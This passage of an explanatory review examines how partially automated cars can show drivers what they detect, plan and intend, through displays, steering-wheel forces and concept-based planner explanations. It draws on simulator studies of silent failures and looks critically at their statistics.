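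Obeying a takeover request is also an ambiguous sign of trust. It shows that the driver believed the agent, but a driver who distrusted the car's driving would also take over. A Level 2 driver who trusted the automation too much would fail to intervene when it was wrong, and this experiment gave drivers no chance to make that mistake.

Letting drivers ask for explanations seems like a good compromise between too much talk and too little, but few drivers used the option much. Nine of the 30 never asked for anything, and only three asked about more than four of the events. Twelve preferred this option, some because it was less distracting and gave them a sense of control. But drivers reported more effort with it, and some thought asking questions during a takeover was dangerous. A driver also has to suspect a problem before asking about it. The drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track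 expected the car to steer around the obstacle, so they would have had no reason to ask.

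## Does it help when the car shows what it detects, what it plans and how sure it is?

A driver who doesn't suspect a problem won't ask the car a question, but may notice an error on a display that is always visible. Researchers have tried displays that put a box around each detected object, displays that draw the car's planned path for the next few seconds, and displays that show how certain the car is or how close it is to its limits.

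The graphics can appear on an ordinary screen or on an augmented-reality head-up display, which projects them onto the windshield so that a box appears around the real pedestrian and a line appears along the real lane. Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) point out in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations* that with a head-up display, the driver doesn't have to look down. Experimenters can imitate this display in a simulator by adding the graphics to the projected road scene.

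### What each display lets a driver infer

A box around a pedestrian means the car has detected something there, and a label shows what the car has classified it as. The driver can check both against the road and spot mistakes, such as a box around a shadow. But boxes don't show what the car will do, and a car that has detected a pedestrian may still pass too close.

A displayed path shows where the car plans to go. If the path has a mark for each second, the spacing also shows the planned speed. At 50 km/h the marks are about 14 metres apart, and they are closer together where the car plans to slow down. The path doesn't show why the car chose it. When it runs through a pedestrian, the car may have failed to detect them, or it may have detected them and expect them to wait at the kerb. A line marking where the car expects the pedestrian to walk would show which is true. Colley, Rädler and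 colleagues treat such predictions about the car's surroundings as a separate kind of information to display.

With boxes and a path together, the driver can distinguish four situations:

| | Path avoids the pedestrian | Path crosses the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| **Box around the pedestrian** | The car is probably coping | The car has detected the pedestrian, but expects them to wait or has planned badly |
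| **No box** | The car is avoiding them by luck or for some other reason | The car has probably missed them, and the driver should brake |

Boxes around detected objects don't by themselves show whether the car plans to avoid a pedestrian, and a planned path alone doesn't show whether the car has detected one. If the path happens to avoid a pedestrian the car hasn't detected, a driver who sees only the path can't tell that the car may change its plan at any moment.

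A display of uncertainty warns that the car may be about to make a mistake, without showing which one. A driver who knows that the car is working poorly in fog can put both hands on the wheel before there is any object to highlight on the display or avoid. But the car can only display uncertainty that it can measure. If it fails to detect a pedestrian, it has no detection to be uncertain about, and the display may show high confidence that the road is clear.

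### A pedestrian without a box

Suppose a Level 2 car is travelling through a town at 50 km/h. Its display shows the planned path for the next four seconds, or about 56 metres. A pedestrian steps off the kerb at that distance, and the car doesn't detect them.

The driver sees the pedestrian and notices that the people on the pavement have blue boxes while this one has none. The missing box is suspicious, although it might only be late. The driver then looks at the planned path, which runs straight through the place where the pedestrian is heading, with no stop before it. A late box would not matter if the car were already planning to stop, but the car has neither marked the pedestrian nor planned to avoid them, so the driver brakes. If it takes a second to notice the mismatch and another 1.5 seconds to get a foot on the brake, the car covers 35 metres before braking starts. Hard braking at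 7 m/s² takes another 14 metres, and the car stops about 7 metres short of the pedestrian.

Without the display, the driver can judge only by the car's movement. A car that has missed the pedestrian moves exactly like one that has detected them, until the point where it should start braking. A car that brakes gently, at 3.5 m/s², needs 28 metres to stop, so the driver would see no difference until it was 28 metres away. A driver who waits for it to brake, sees that it doesn't and then takes 1.5 seconds to react has only 7 metres left to brake, and the car would hit the pedestrian at about 36 km/h. In this example, the display shows the error two seconds before the car should start braking.

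A driver who doesn't trust the car would brake as soon as they saw the pedestrian and wouldn't need the display. On the Swedish test track, the drivers who waited for the car to act were those with high trust in it. They have the most to gain from a display like this but may be the least inclined to check it.

When a display draws boxes around the objects the car has detected, a missing box is hard to notice. The boxes draw the driver's eye to detected objects, which least need the driver's attention. On a busy street, the driver would have to find the one pedestrian without a box among many with one. The driver must also know when to expect a box. If boxes normally appear at 40 metres, a pedestrian without one at 55 metres is not unusual. If boxes flicker on and off, drivers will learn to ignore a missing one. When a pedestrian is still hidden behind a parked van, the display can't show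 a box, so the driver learns nothing from its absence.

A planned path that crosses a pedestrian should be easier to notice than a missing box around the pedestrian, because the overlap is visible on the display. This suggests that when the system fails without warning, drivers would benefit more from seeing the path than from seeing boxes.

### Six silent failures in one drive

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested both displays in a driving simulator with 48 drivers aged 23 to 42. A quarter saw labelled boxes: blue for pedestrians, red for vehicles and obstacles, and yellow for traffic lights and signs. A quarter saw the planned path as a green line reaching three to five seconds ahead, with a shaded area showing the stopping margin. Another quarter saw both, and the rest had no display. Half of each group drove by day and half at night, so each combination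 had six drivers.

Every driver went through six silent failures on a loop through a simulated town. In three of them the hazard was in plain view: a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a parked car pulling out, and roadworks. In the other three the hazard was hidden at first. One pedestrian came out from behind an advertising board and another from behind a parked car, and trees and fences blocked the view at a junction where the car was turning left. The hazard or the object hiding it was visible for at least eight seconds.

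The simulated car replayed a route that the experimenters had driven and recorded, so that each failure would be the same for everyone. They added the graphics to the recording. To create a failure, they left out the box, drew the path through the hazard, or did both, depending on the group. The car gave no warning. They counted a takeover once the driver had turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pushed the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way down. After each event, drivers rated their situation awareness, their trust in the car and how safe they felt.

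The table gives the differences that Wang and colleagues found between groups or conditions. A dash means that they found no reliable difference.

| Comparison | Situation awareness | Trust | Time left at takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, compared with no display | +0.61 | – | – |
| Path, compared with no display | – | +15.5 | – |
| Boxes and path, compared with no display | – | +20.8 | – |
| Night, compared with day | −0.25 | −7.6 | −0.59 s |
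| Visible hazard, compared with hidden | – | +8.2 | +1.06 s |

Awareness scores ranged from 2.3 to 7 with a standard deviation of 0.9, so the effect of the boxes was about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Trust scores ranged from 0 to 91 with a standard deviation of 27, so the two effects on trust were roughly 0.6 and 0.8 standard deviations. None of the displays changed how safe drivers felt.

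Drivers who saw only boxes rated their awareness 0.45 points higher than those who saw both boxes and path. This is surprising because the combined display contains everything the driver needs for the comparison in the pedestrian example. Wang and colleagues suggest that it overloaded drivers with information. They may be right, but this explanation remains a guess because they did not give drivers a separate workload questionnaire.

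Light and visibility affected takeovers far more than any display did. The odds of a successful takeover were about 15 times lower at night than by day and about 9 times higher with visible hazards than with hidden ones. Drivers' awareness was lower at night in Wang and colleagues' results, which fits the missed takeovers better than the "night-time vigilance effect" they describe, in which drivers are more aware at night. Drivers were more likely to tense the muscles of an arm or leg at night, so they may have been more wary without knowing more about the situation.

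Overall, drivers took over in time in 186 of 218 events, with an average of 1.1 seconds to spare. (With 48 drivers and six failures each, there should have been 288 events.)

### What the mediation analysis can show

Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays helped drivers take over by making them more aware. They base this on a mediation analysis, which splits a display's effect into two parts. The indirect effect works through awareness and equals *ab*, where *a* is how much the display raises awareness and *b* is how much each point of awareness raises a driver's tendency to take over in time. The direct effect, *c′*, is the display's effect on that tendency in other ways. The total effect is *ab* + *c′*.

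For the boxes, *a* was 0.840 and *b* was 0.512, so the indirect effect was about 0.43. Wang and colleagues report both parts for each display but not their sum, which is calculated in the last column. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Display | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.431 (0.173 to 0.688) | 0.009 (−0.679 to 0.696) | 0.440 |
| Path | 0.327 (0.084 to 0.570) | −0.342 (−0.998 to 0.313) | −0.015 |
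| Boxes and path | 0.209 (0.019 to 0.400) | −0.018 (−0.636 to 0.601) | 0.191 |

The effects are measured in standard deviations of drivers' underlying tendency to take over. If 80% of drivers succeed without a display, a total effect of 0.44 would raise this to about 90%, a large benefit. The total effect of showing the path alone is practically zero. Its estimated indirect effect is positive, but something else about the path may have cancelled this out. On these figures, a carmaker would have no reason to expect more successful takeovers from adding a path display.

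All three indirect effects are reliable and none of the direct effects are, so Wang and colleagues describe the result as consistent with "full mediation", meaning that the displays worked only through awareness. The confidence intervals for the direct effects are too wide to support this, because the boxes could have had a substantial direct effect in either direction. The team calculated that the experiment had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display.

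There is also a problem with *b*. Because the experimenters assigned the displays at random, they can attribute the difference in awareness between groups to the displays. But they couldn't assign awareness at random, and a driver who was rested or experienced would probably have been more aware and quicker to take over, with or without a display. Drivers also rated their awareness after the event, and someone who has just braked in time is likely to report having understood the situation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. They also measured brain activity and found a weak link between higher ratings and less of the alpha rhythm that usually weakens when people pay visual attention. This is some evidence that the ratings reflect more than hindsight.

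The experiment is hard to apply to everyday driving for two reasons. First, the drivers had practised on one failure and then met six more within about half an hour, so they must have been looking for errors. On the Swedish test track, the car failed only once, after half an hour. Second, the simulator also recorded needless takeovers, but Wang and colleagues analysed only whether and how early drivers responded to real failures. Drivers who saw boxes may therefore have become better at recognising failures, or just quicker to brake at anything.

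### Paths on the windshield

Jung, Labriola and Baek (2023), in *Projecting the planned trajectory of a Level-2 automated vehicle in the windshield*, had already studied displaying the planned path during silent failures. *Walking the Line*, which appears to outline the same experiment, describes participants in a simulator supervising an automated car that was going to crash without asking them to take over. Some saw the car's planned route on an augmented-reality head-up display, and the others did not. The idea was that drivers who saw the route lead into an obstacle might notice the coming crash in time. According to Wang and colleagues, showing the path improved drivers' takeover responses.

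That is hard to reconcile with the 2026 experiment, in which showing the path had a total effect of about zero. With only 12 drivers in each of its groups, chance could account for the difference. Wang and colleagues also used hazards that were hidden at first. A path through an empty stretch of road beside an advertising board looks normal until the pedestrian appears.

*Augmented Reality Head-Up Display* (Feierle, Schlichtherle and Bengler, 2022) provides the clearest behavioural evidence. In the study, 52 participants supervised a partially automated car on a simulated city drive. The car malfunctioned twice without a takeover request, once in speed control and once in steering. Drivers with an augmented-reality head-up display took over sooner and crashed less often than drivers with a baseline display. They also spent less of their time looking at the instrument cluster behind the steering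 wheel, and their workload was no higher. Among drivers who avoided a crash, the display made no difference to how well they controlled the car afterwards.

This experiment compares crashes directly instead of inferring safety from drivers' awareness. A head-up display that prevents some crashes is worth having, but the number of crashes was high in both groups, so the display doesn't make the driver a reliable backup. Feierle and colleagues conclude that a partially automated car in a city needs another safeguard for when the driver fails to catch the car's error.

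We learn less from studies without a takeover. For *Shared intention and shared awareness for conditional automated driving* (2024), 394 people in Australia watched six 10-to-15-second videos of automated driving with no display, with the planned path, or with the path and boxes marking what the car detected. The path lowered their stress and made the display seem more useful, and adding the boxes made it seem more useful still. But lower stress would be a bad sign if the car were about to hit someone, and because the viewers had no controls, we don't know whether they would have braked.

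### Trust in a car that keeps failing

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, drivers rated their trust in the car after each event, and in every event the car had been about to hit something. Drivers who could see its planned path trusted it considerably more than those who couldn't, but they were not reliably better at taking over. Their additional trust seems misplaced. The displayed path may make the car look competent even when it leads into a pedestrian.

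Alternatively, someone who can see where the car is going may reasonably feel better able to rely on it, because its errors no longer come as a surprise. The questionnaire can't separate trust in the automation from trust in the automation and display together. To tell them apart, experimenters would have to see what drivers do when the display is wrong or incomplete. For instance, the displayed path might look fine when the car has missed a cyclist who is about to cross it, and a driver with well-placed trust would still be watching the road.

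Displays can also reassure people falsely, like the lane display that Carsten and Martens described. A box around a pedestrian proves only that some part of the software has detected them. In a simulation, the experimenters make sure the boxes and the path agree with what the car does, but in an end-to-end car, the boxes may come from an output that has little influence on the driving. A pedestrian could then have a box and still not affect the car's plan, and a driver who had learned to look for missing boxes would see nothing wrong. The planned path is a better safeguard here, provided it is the path the car will actually follow.

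### Showing how close the car is to its limits

A car can calculate some of its limits in advance. For example, automated steering can handle sideways acceleration only up to a limit, *a*ₘₐₓ. A car at speed *v* in a bend of radius *r* has a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r*, so the highest speed the steering can manage is √(*a*ₘₐₓ*r*). If the limit is 2 m/s² and the map gives a radius of 280 metres, that speed is 23.7 m/s, or 85 km/h. A car approaching at 110 km/h can therefore warn its driver well before the bend.

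Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, built an indicator based on this idea. A cloud on the instrument cluster was yellow when the car approached a limit, and larger and red when it was about to reach one. A message gave the cause and what to do, such as "Sharp bend, reduce speed to 85 km/h". Drivers with this display also got sounds and steering-wheel signals when the automation handed back control. A comparison group had a basic visual display that showed only which functions were on. The 40 volunteers, aged 39 to 65, drove a Level 2 simulator in three weekly sessions.

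The first and last drives each contained 20 bends, traffic jams, patches of fog and stretches with worn or missing lane markings. Four of these caused the automation to suspend some or all of its functions. Monsaingeon and colleagues measured how far drivers strayed from the centre of the lane afterwards, and asked them what the system could and couldn't do:

| | Limits display | Basic display |
|---|---|---|
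| Distance from lane centre, fog, last drive | 0.29 m | 0.43 m |
| Distance from lane centre, bend, last drive | 0.64 m | 0.65 m |
| Distance from lane centre, no markings, last drive | 1.01 m | 1.14 m |
| Knowing that the system can't handle every bend (0 to 10) | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| Knowing that cruise control can't always brake enough (0 to 10) | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Workload (0 to 60) | 21.6 | 16.2 |

The differences in the bend and without markings were not reliable, nor was the difference in how closely drivers followed a slow vehicle in traffic. The limits display improved driving only in fog, where the effect was moderate (Cohen's *d* of 0.65, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation).

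The display improved drivers' knowledge on only 2 of 12 questions, few enough that chance may have played a part. Even with the display, drivers scored 3.8 out of 10 on the limits of braking, so most still believed the car could brake for any slow vehicle. They knew more than the other group about the system's limits in bends but steered no better after reaching one. Experience had a clearer effect, as both groups steered better in bends and without lane markings on the last drive than on the first. The display did not speed up this learning.

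Before a bend too sharp for the automation, drivers with the limits display spent about five times as much of their time looking at the instrument cluster as the others did. The share is 10% in the paper's text, which would be tolerable, but above 40% in its table. Monsaingeon and colleagues take this as a sign of appropriate attention, but drivers looking at the cluster are not watching a bend they will soon have to steer through. In fog, where the display did help, drivers who had it looked at the cluster no more than the others did. Monsaingeon and colleagues think these drivers saw the size and colour of the cloud in their peripheral vision without reading the message. The sounds or the steering-wheel signals could equally explain the benefit, since drivers with the limits display got them at the same time.

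Trust increased more between the first and last drives in the group with the limits display, even though that group's driving had hardly improved. Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that information about how the automation works reassures drivers. It is odd for a display of what a system can't do to increase trust, unless drivers trust the system to warn them. That trust would be justified for sharp bends and thick fog, which the display covered, but not for a pedestrian the car has failed to detect.

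Seppelt and Lee had better results with a continuous display of the limits of cruise control. According to Monsaingeon and colleagues, that display gave drivers a more accurate idea of the limits at low speed and left them more time before a collision when a situation called for emergency braking. In their own 2023 experiment, Monsaingeon and colleagues found neither a larger gap nor better braking in traffic jams. Seppelt and Lee's display included a sound that was always on, while the limits display in the 2023 experiment played its sounds only after the automation had reached a limit. A continuous sound that changes as the car nears its limit lets a driver hear trouble building up, much like the remarks of Norman's imagined first officer.

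### How sure is the car?

When sensors pick up a weak or ambiguous signal, the car can display its overall uncertainty. In *Automation transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) studied such a display in highly automated driving, where people could do other things until the car needed them. Drivers who saw the display calibrated their trust better, were more aware of the situation before a critical event and took over more safely. Eye tracking suggested that they could adjust where they looked to the level of uncertainty, which would also be useful to drivers who have to supervise the car.

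The display also significantly raised drivers' workload and interfered with their other tasks. This is a nuisance for someone reading while the car drives, but at Level 2 the display would distract the driver from supervising the car. The experiment doesn't show whether better timing of the driver's attention would make up for this at Level 2.

Information about confidence does not always help people judge when automation is wrong. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), participants chose the best uninhabited vehicle for a task, with advice from an automated system. Greater transparency made them more accurate in deciding when to accept the advice, but information about the system's confidence did not. One explanation is that people can check the system's reasons against the situation but have to take its confidence level on trust. The task was not driving, and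 drivers have much less time for such checks, but the result is a reason not to replace boxes and paths with a single confidence gauge. Wang and colleagues left confidence scores off their boxes to avoid overloading drivers.

Uncertainty displays also fail if the driver doesn't see them change. In a doctoral thesis, Kunze criticises earlier designs because drivers have to look straight at them, so someone busy with another task is likely to miss a change. A Level 2 driver who is watching the road, as they should be, could also miss a gauge on the instrument cluster moving into the red.

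## Can feedback through the steering wheel convey what the car intends?

A driver watching the road can miss a change on a gauge but will probably notice the wheel pulling in their hands, which they would also use to make any correction. The driver can tell from the pull which way the automation is steering, but not why it is steering that way.

### Sharing the wheel or taking turns

In traded control, the driver and the automation steer at different times, as in the Teslas in Nordhoff's interviews. In shared control, both steer at once. The engineers Sheridan and Verplank drew this distinction in 1978 (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022, *Shared control versus traded control in driving*).

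Haptic shared control means sharing through forces that the driver can feel. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, describe how it works. A motor and the driver both turn the steering wheel, and the position of the wheel still determines where the car goes. The motor often imitates a spring. The software calculates the wheel angle that its planned path requires, *θ*ₚ, and compares it with the actual angle, *θ*. The motor then applies a torque, or turning force, of

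*τ* = *K*(*θ*ₚ − *θ*)

where *K* is the stiffness of the spring. Suppose *K* is 0.1 newton metres (N m) per degree. If the planned path needs the wheel 10 degrees to the left and the driver is holding it straight, the motor pulls left with 1 N m. The pull weakens as the driver gives way, and disappears at 10 degrees.

If the stiffness *K* is zero, the driver has full manual control, and if it is very large, the car in effect steers itself. In between, a stiffer spring gives more help but is harder to override. Abbink and colleagues found that none of the researchers who used a fixed stiffness explained how they chose it, and that most seemed to have relied on trial and error.

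### What a pull can and cannot carry

A force on the steering wheel acts on the driver's arms immediately and can trigger a reflex, whereas saying "Car is braking" takes about a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. Abbink and colleagues describe a simulator experiment in which drivers had to swerve around sudden obstacles. The steering wheel's motor made the wheel looser around the angle that led into the obstacle, making it easier to steer away, and then guided drivers past on whichever side they chose. Drivers responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner than without help, and crashed less. Because the experiment compared this help with unassisted driving, it doesn't show how much sooner drivers would respond to a force than to a spoken warning.

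The direction of a pull is clear, but its strength is ambiguous. With the spring above, a pull of 2 N m means that the planned angle is 20 degrees away. If the software has doubled the stiffness, the same pull means 10 degrees. Some designs stiffen the wheel as danger increases, so a strong pull can mean a large turn or an urgent one. The driver can find out which by letting the wheel move until the pull fades, but must then follow the car's plan before judging it.

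Of the three levels of transparency, the pull conveys the car's state and what it will do in the next moment or two, but not the reasons. A pull to the left feels the same whether the car is making room for a cyclist or following an old lane marking towards oncoming traffic.

A force can represent a fact about the road if the driver knows the code in advance. In *Haptic feedback of front car motion can improve driving control* (Cheng, Geng and colleagues, 2024), 15 people in a simulator felt the movements of the car ahead as if an elastic band connected them to it. They drove more smoothly, kept closer to the road and reported less mental load. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) assigns cues to particular road and traffic situations for drivers who are busy with something else. A code like this could cover a handful of reasons, but the driver would have to remember what each cue meant while deciding whether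 to intervene.

The absence of a pull is harder to interpret. When the driver's steering already matches the planned path, the force may be too weak to feel, and de Winter and colleagues point out that the driver then can't tell from the wheel whether the system is on. Volvo's Pilot Assist, for example, also needs status lights. The absence of a pull may also mean that the car has failed to detect something. On the Swedish test track, the obstacle lay straight ahead in the car's lane. A lane-keeping system that hasn't detected such an obstacle wouldn't steer around it, so the driver would have felt nothing unusual.

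### Twenty-four drivers and an undetected motorcyclist

When the car steers towards someone it has failed to detect, the pull on the steering wheel can reveal the error. George and colleagues tested this in a simulator at Delft University of Technology with 24 drivers, who wore a virtual-reality headset and held a motorised steering wheel. The car kept to 50 km/h on a two-way country road, and the drivers could not change its speed. They had to overtake nine vehicles travelling at 40 km/h by swerving into the opposite lane, where five other vehicles came towards them.

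Each driver completed one drive with manual steering, four with haptic shared control and four with traded control, each lasting about 103 seconds. In the automated drives, the car followed a recorded route that at one point crossed the path of a motorcyclist, as if the car had failed to detect them. The car would hit the motorcyclist unless the driver intervened. This silent failure occurred in every automated drive, but the motorcyclist's position changed from drive to drive.

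Under traded control, the automation gave up its authority when the driver applied more than 0.2 N m of torque, and gradually took over again once the driver's torque had stayed below that threshold for more than a second. Drivers could take control very easily, because 0.2 N m on a wheel 38 centimetres across is a push of about one newton at the rim, roughly the weight of a small apple.

George and colleagues also measured torque conflict, which is how strongly the driver and the automation push against each other. They multiply the two torques and reverse the sign, counting only torques above 0.2 N m. If left is positive and right negative, a driver pushing left with 1.5 N m against a motor pushing right with 1 N m produces a conflict of −(1.5 × −1) = 1.5. Some invented cases show how the measure behaves:

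| Driver | Automation | Conflict | Combined torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 N m left | 1.0 N m right | 1.5 | 0.5 N m left |
| 3.0 N m left | 0.5 N m right | 1.5 | 2.5 N m left |
| 1.5 N m left | 1.5 N m right | 2.25 | 0 |
| 1.5 N m left | 1.0 N m left | 0 | 2.5 N m left |

The first two cases have the same conflict score, although the driver barely prevails in one and easily in the other. *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama, 2015) uses a measure that can separate such cases. It pairs the driver's and the automation's torque with the car's sideways speed, which shows who is pushing in the direction the car is moving.

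When the driver and the automation apply equal and opposite torques, the wheel may not turn at all. *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm* (2020) reports a simulation in which the two commands cancelled out and the wheel stayed almost straight. If the driver and the car are trying to pass an obstacle on different sides, the result could be worse than either plan. In the simulation, the problem largely went away when the automation adjusted its stiffness in response to the driver.

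### Faster reactions, with a complication

George and colleagues found the following differences between the two kinds of control, measured in standard deviations:

| Measure | Shared control, compared with traded control |
|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | 1.33 shorter |
| Number of takeovers | 1.37 more |
| Driver's maximum torque | 0.57 lower |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | 0.35 longer |
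| Torque conflict, steering reversals, jerkiness, deviation from the recorded route | No reliable difference |

The large difference in reaction time may come partly from how it was measured. Under traded control, reaction time ended when the driver took authority from the automation. Under shared control, it ended when torque conflict began. Drivers sharing control may already have been pushing on the wheel, so conflict could begin as soon as the motor pushed the other way, before they had noticed anything wrong. This problem also affects the count of takeovers. Time to collision avoids it by depending on where the vehicles were, and that measure also favoured shared control, but by much less.

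Drivers may have reacted faster in these results because they were already steering, rather than because they felt where the car was going. De Winter and colleagues discuss an older experiment by Flemisch and colleagues (2008) in which a sensor failed just before a curve. Drivers sharing control stayed on the road, while all those using ordinary automation drove off it. The failure handed the steering back to the driver without warning, so the drivers who stayed on the road could no longer feel the car's plan through the wheel, but they had been steering all along.

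The participants also had good reason to be alert, because the researchers had told them that the system might make detection errors that could lead to a collision, and it then failed about once every two minutes. A driver whose car has steered correctly for months might hold the wheel loosely and let it turn. De Winter and colleagues suggest that a driver could be "hands-on" but "mind-off", and say there is little evidence that shared control prevents this.

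### Feeling understood by a fixed controller

After each automated drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five of these drew on the properties of meaningful human control, and George and colleagues predicted 15 links between those ratings and what the drivers did:

| Drivers' rating | Links predicted | Links confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control | 5 | 0 |
| The car understood my intentions | 2 | 1 |
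| I understood the car's behaviour | 2 | 0 |
| We were working towards the same goal | 4 | 0 |
| I felt responsible | 2 | 0 |

The confirmed link was with torque conflict. The less the driver and the car pushed against each other, the more the driver felt that the car understood them. This link had a *p*-value of about 0.001 and is probably real. If no links existed, 15 tests would have about a 54% chance of producing at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold, but only about a 1.5% chance of producing even one result this strong.

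Neither torque conflict nor how often drivers reversed their steering predicted drivers' sense of understanding the car, although George and colleagues expected both to. Drivers could plausibly learn from resistance at the wheel that the car had a different plan without understanding it better, but the experiment was too small to establish this. The published slope and *p*-value for torque conflict imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.33 to 0.07, so conflict may still have a modest effect on drivers' sense of understanding.

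Contrary to one prediction, drivers who reacted later to the failure, and so had less time to avoid a crash, tended to feel more in control (*p* = 0.014, which is weak evidence among 15 tests). George and colleagues consider complacency as an explanation but point out that drivers sharing control both felt more in control and reacted sooner. That doesn't rule complacency out, because their analysis had already adjusted for the difference between the two kinds of control. They also suggest that late reactions require bigger corrections, which make drivers feel more in control.

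The car in this experiment followed a recorded route with fixed settings, so it would have taken the same route even if a driver had wanted to stay behind a slow vehicle. It therefore did not track drivers' reasons, except by giving way when they steered. Drivers still felt better understood when it resisted their steering less, and George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning may be enough to make drivers feel understood.

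A carmaker could therefore raise its ratings by making the wheel easier to turn, without making the car respond better to anyone's reasons. *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering* reports an experiment in which more steering support in upcoming curves reduced torque conflict by 70% and steering effort by 81%, and drivers preferred it. Less resistance is more comfortable, but it also gives the driver less warning that the car has a different plan.

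Drivers' ratings of their own understanding are no better as evidence that they follow the car's reasons. The questionnaire asked whether they sufficiently understood the car's "behaviours", and someone who had learned to expect a pull towards motorcyclists could agree without knowing what caused it. In an exploratory comparison, drivers rated this statement higher under shared control, although the wheel conveyed no reasons in either condition. To test whether drivers follow the car's reasons, researchers would have to stop the simulation just after a pull, ask what the car was responding to, and check the answer.

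Drivers' written comments give some idea of what they meant by understanding. Two drivers wrote that gentle forces helped them understand what the car intended, but another found strong forces intrusive. One felt misunderstood when the car returned to its lane too early. The two researchers who sorted these comments initially agreed on only 38 of 57 factors. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, was −0.20. Kappa can be misleadingly low when one category dominates, but another measure gave 0.54, which is still modest. The researchers settled their disagreements by discussion.

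George and colleagues present the findings as preliminary evidence for their method, not as general facts about drivers. The participants were 23 to 36 years old and came from the university community. They couldn't brake, which is what many drivers would do first on seeing a car steer towards a motorcyclist. Both controllers also lacked features a real car might have, such as audible warnings.

The controller in *Adaptive Haptic Shared Control for Vehicle Steering* adapted its look-ahead time to each of 16 drivers, settling on an average of 0.46 seconds in poor visibility and 1.01 seconds in good visibility. When visibility worsened during the drive, half the drivers accepted the existing support, so the controller kept its good-visibility settings. Low conflict between driver and controller can therefore mean that the driver has adapted to the car. A controller that matches how someone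 steers also does not necessarily respond to their reasons for steering that way.

### Following a pull without knowing the reason

Sometimes the automation correctly pulls the steering wheel in response to something the driver can't see. *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) tested this situation with 11 people in a driving simulator. Each drive had ten obstacles, of which two were invisible to the driver and two others were undetected by the automation. Drivers used haptic shared control, an autopilot they switched on and off with a button, or a safety system that took over only when it predicted a collision.

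| Obstacles hit | Shared control | Autopilot | Safety system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible to the driver | 3 of 66 | 4 of 66 | 19 of 66 |
| Undetected by the automation | 2 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 0 of 66 |
| Visible to both | 1 of 198 | 5 of 198 | 3 of 198 |

With shared control, drivers let the wheel guide them around 63 of the 66 obstacles they couldn't see. They did much worse with the safety system, perhaps because they resisted a strong pull from a wheel that had been passive until then. When the automation had missed the obstacle, which is the case that matters most to a supervising driver, shared control had no advantage over a button.

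Drivers knew in advance that some obstacles would be invisible to them, and the automation never swerved for something that wasn't there, so they could safely follow a pull on the wheel without knowing the reason for it. On a real road, the automation might pull the wheel in response to a shadow, and drivers would need to know the reason for the pull to tell whether there was a real obstacle.

De Winter and colleagues stage a debate in which de Winter argues that drivers shouldn't share control in emergencies at all. Using another simulator experiment, he estimates how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and towards danger in the rest. The estimate is 10 collisions with automation alone, 55 with shared control and strong guidance, and 228 with shared control and weak guidance. He adds that automation alone would still cause fewer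 crashes than shared control if it steered towards danger in a quarter of emergencies. Earlier in the debate, Abbink argues for sharing control in cars whose drivers are still responsible for catching errors. In those cars, feedback through the wheel could be combined with something that gives the reason for the car's steering.

Marcano, Tango and colleagues (2022) tested such a combination in *Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance?* Thirteen drivers in a simulator came up behind a slow truck that blocked the car's view of oncoming traffic. A display indicated that the system needed their help to overtake. If there wasn't enough time to pass, the wheel pushed back with a force that increased with the risk of collision. Drivers were safer with this system than with a conventional Level 2 car, which switched its steering off when the torque on the wheel reached 3 N m, and they preferred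 it. But the Level 2 car had neither the display nor the corrective force, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Researchers could give every driver the same forces but explain them to only half the drivers.

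## Can reasons be read from the planner that drives the car?

When a car explains why it pulled on the wheel, the explanation helps only if it is faithful, meaning that it names what actually caused the decision. "Obstacle ahead" can be true even if the obstacle is not why the car steered. Engineers have tried to get faithful explanations by translating part of a trained network's internal state into words, or by building the planner around human reasons from the start.

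### Named concepts inside a trained planner

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) presents a translation method called the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net). The team came from MIT and the self-driving car company Motional, and *Nature* published a later version in September 2026.

CW-Net changes only the last step of a planner. The planner in this case was an experimental one from Motional. It doesn't take in camera images, because a separate perception module supplies the positions of other road users, and the planner combines these with the map and the route. It then works in four steps:

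1. One network turns the scene into a set of numbers.
2. Another network proposes several candidate paths.
3. A third network combines the scene with each candidate and produces a new set of numbers, *z*, for that path.
4. A final layer turns each *z* into a single score, and the car follows the path with the highest score.

The score estimates how closely a path resembles the one a human would have driven. The planner learned to make this estimate from 80 hours of expert driving. An engineer can see that one path outscored another, but can't see why, because the numbers in *z* aren't labeled.

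CW-Net keeps the first three steps and replaces the final layer with two new ones. The first, a concept classifier, turns *z* into values for named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", "close to another vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second scores the path from those values alone. Kenny and colleagues trained both layers together, the classifier to reproduce labels describing the type of situation in each recorded scene, and the final layer to choose the same path as the original planner. For the published version, the team used 130 million example scenes, according to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

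The car drives as well as before because CW-Net chooses from the same candidate paths as the original planner and has been trained to make the same choice. On nuPlan, a large benchmark of simulated driving, its results were within 1% of the original planner's on every measure. The same training means that CW-Net doesn't make the car drive any better. If the original planner would choose a path that hits a cyclist, CW-Net learns to choose it too.

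### What a high percentage means

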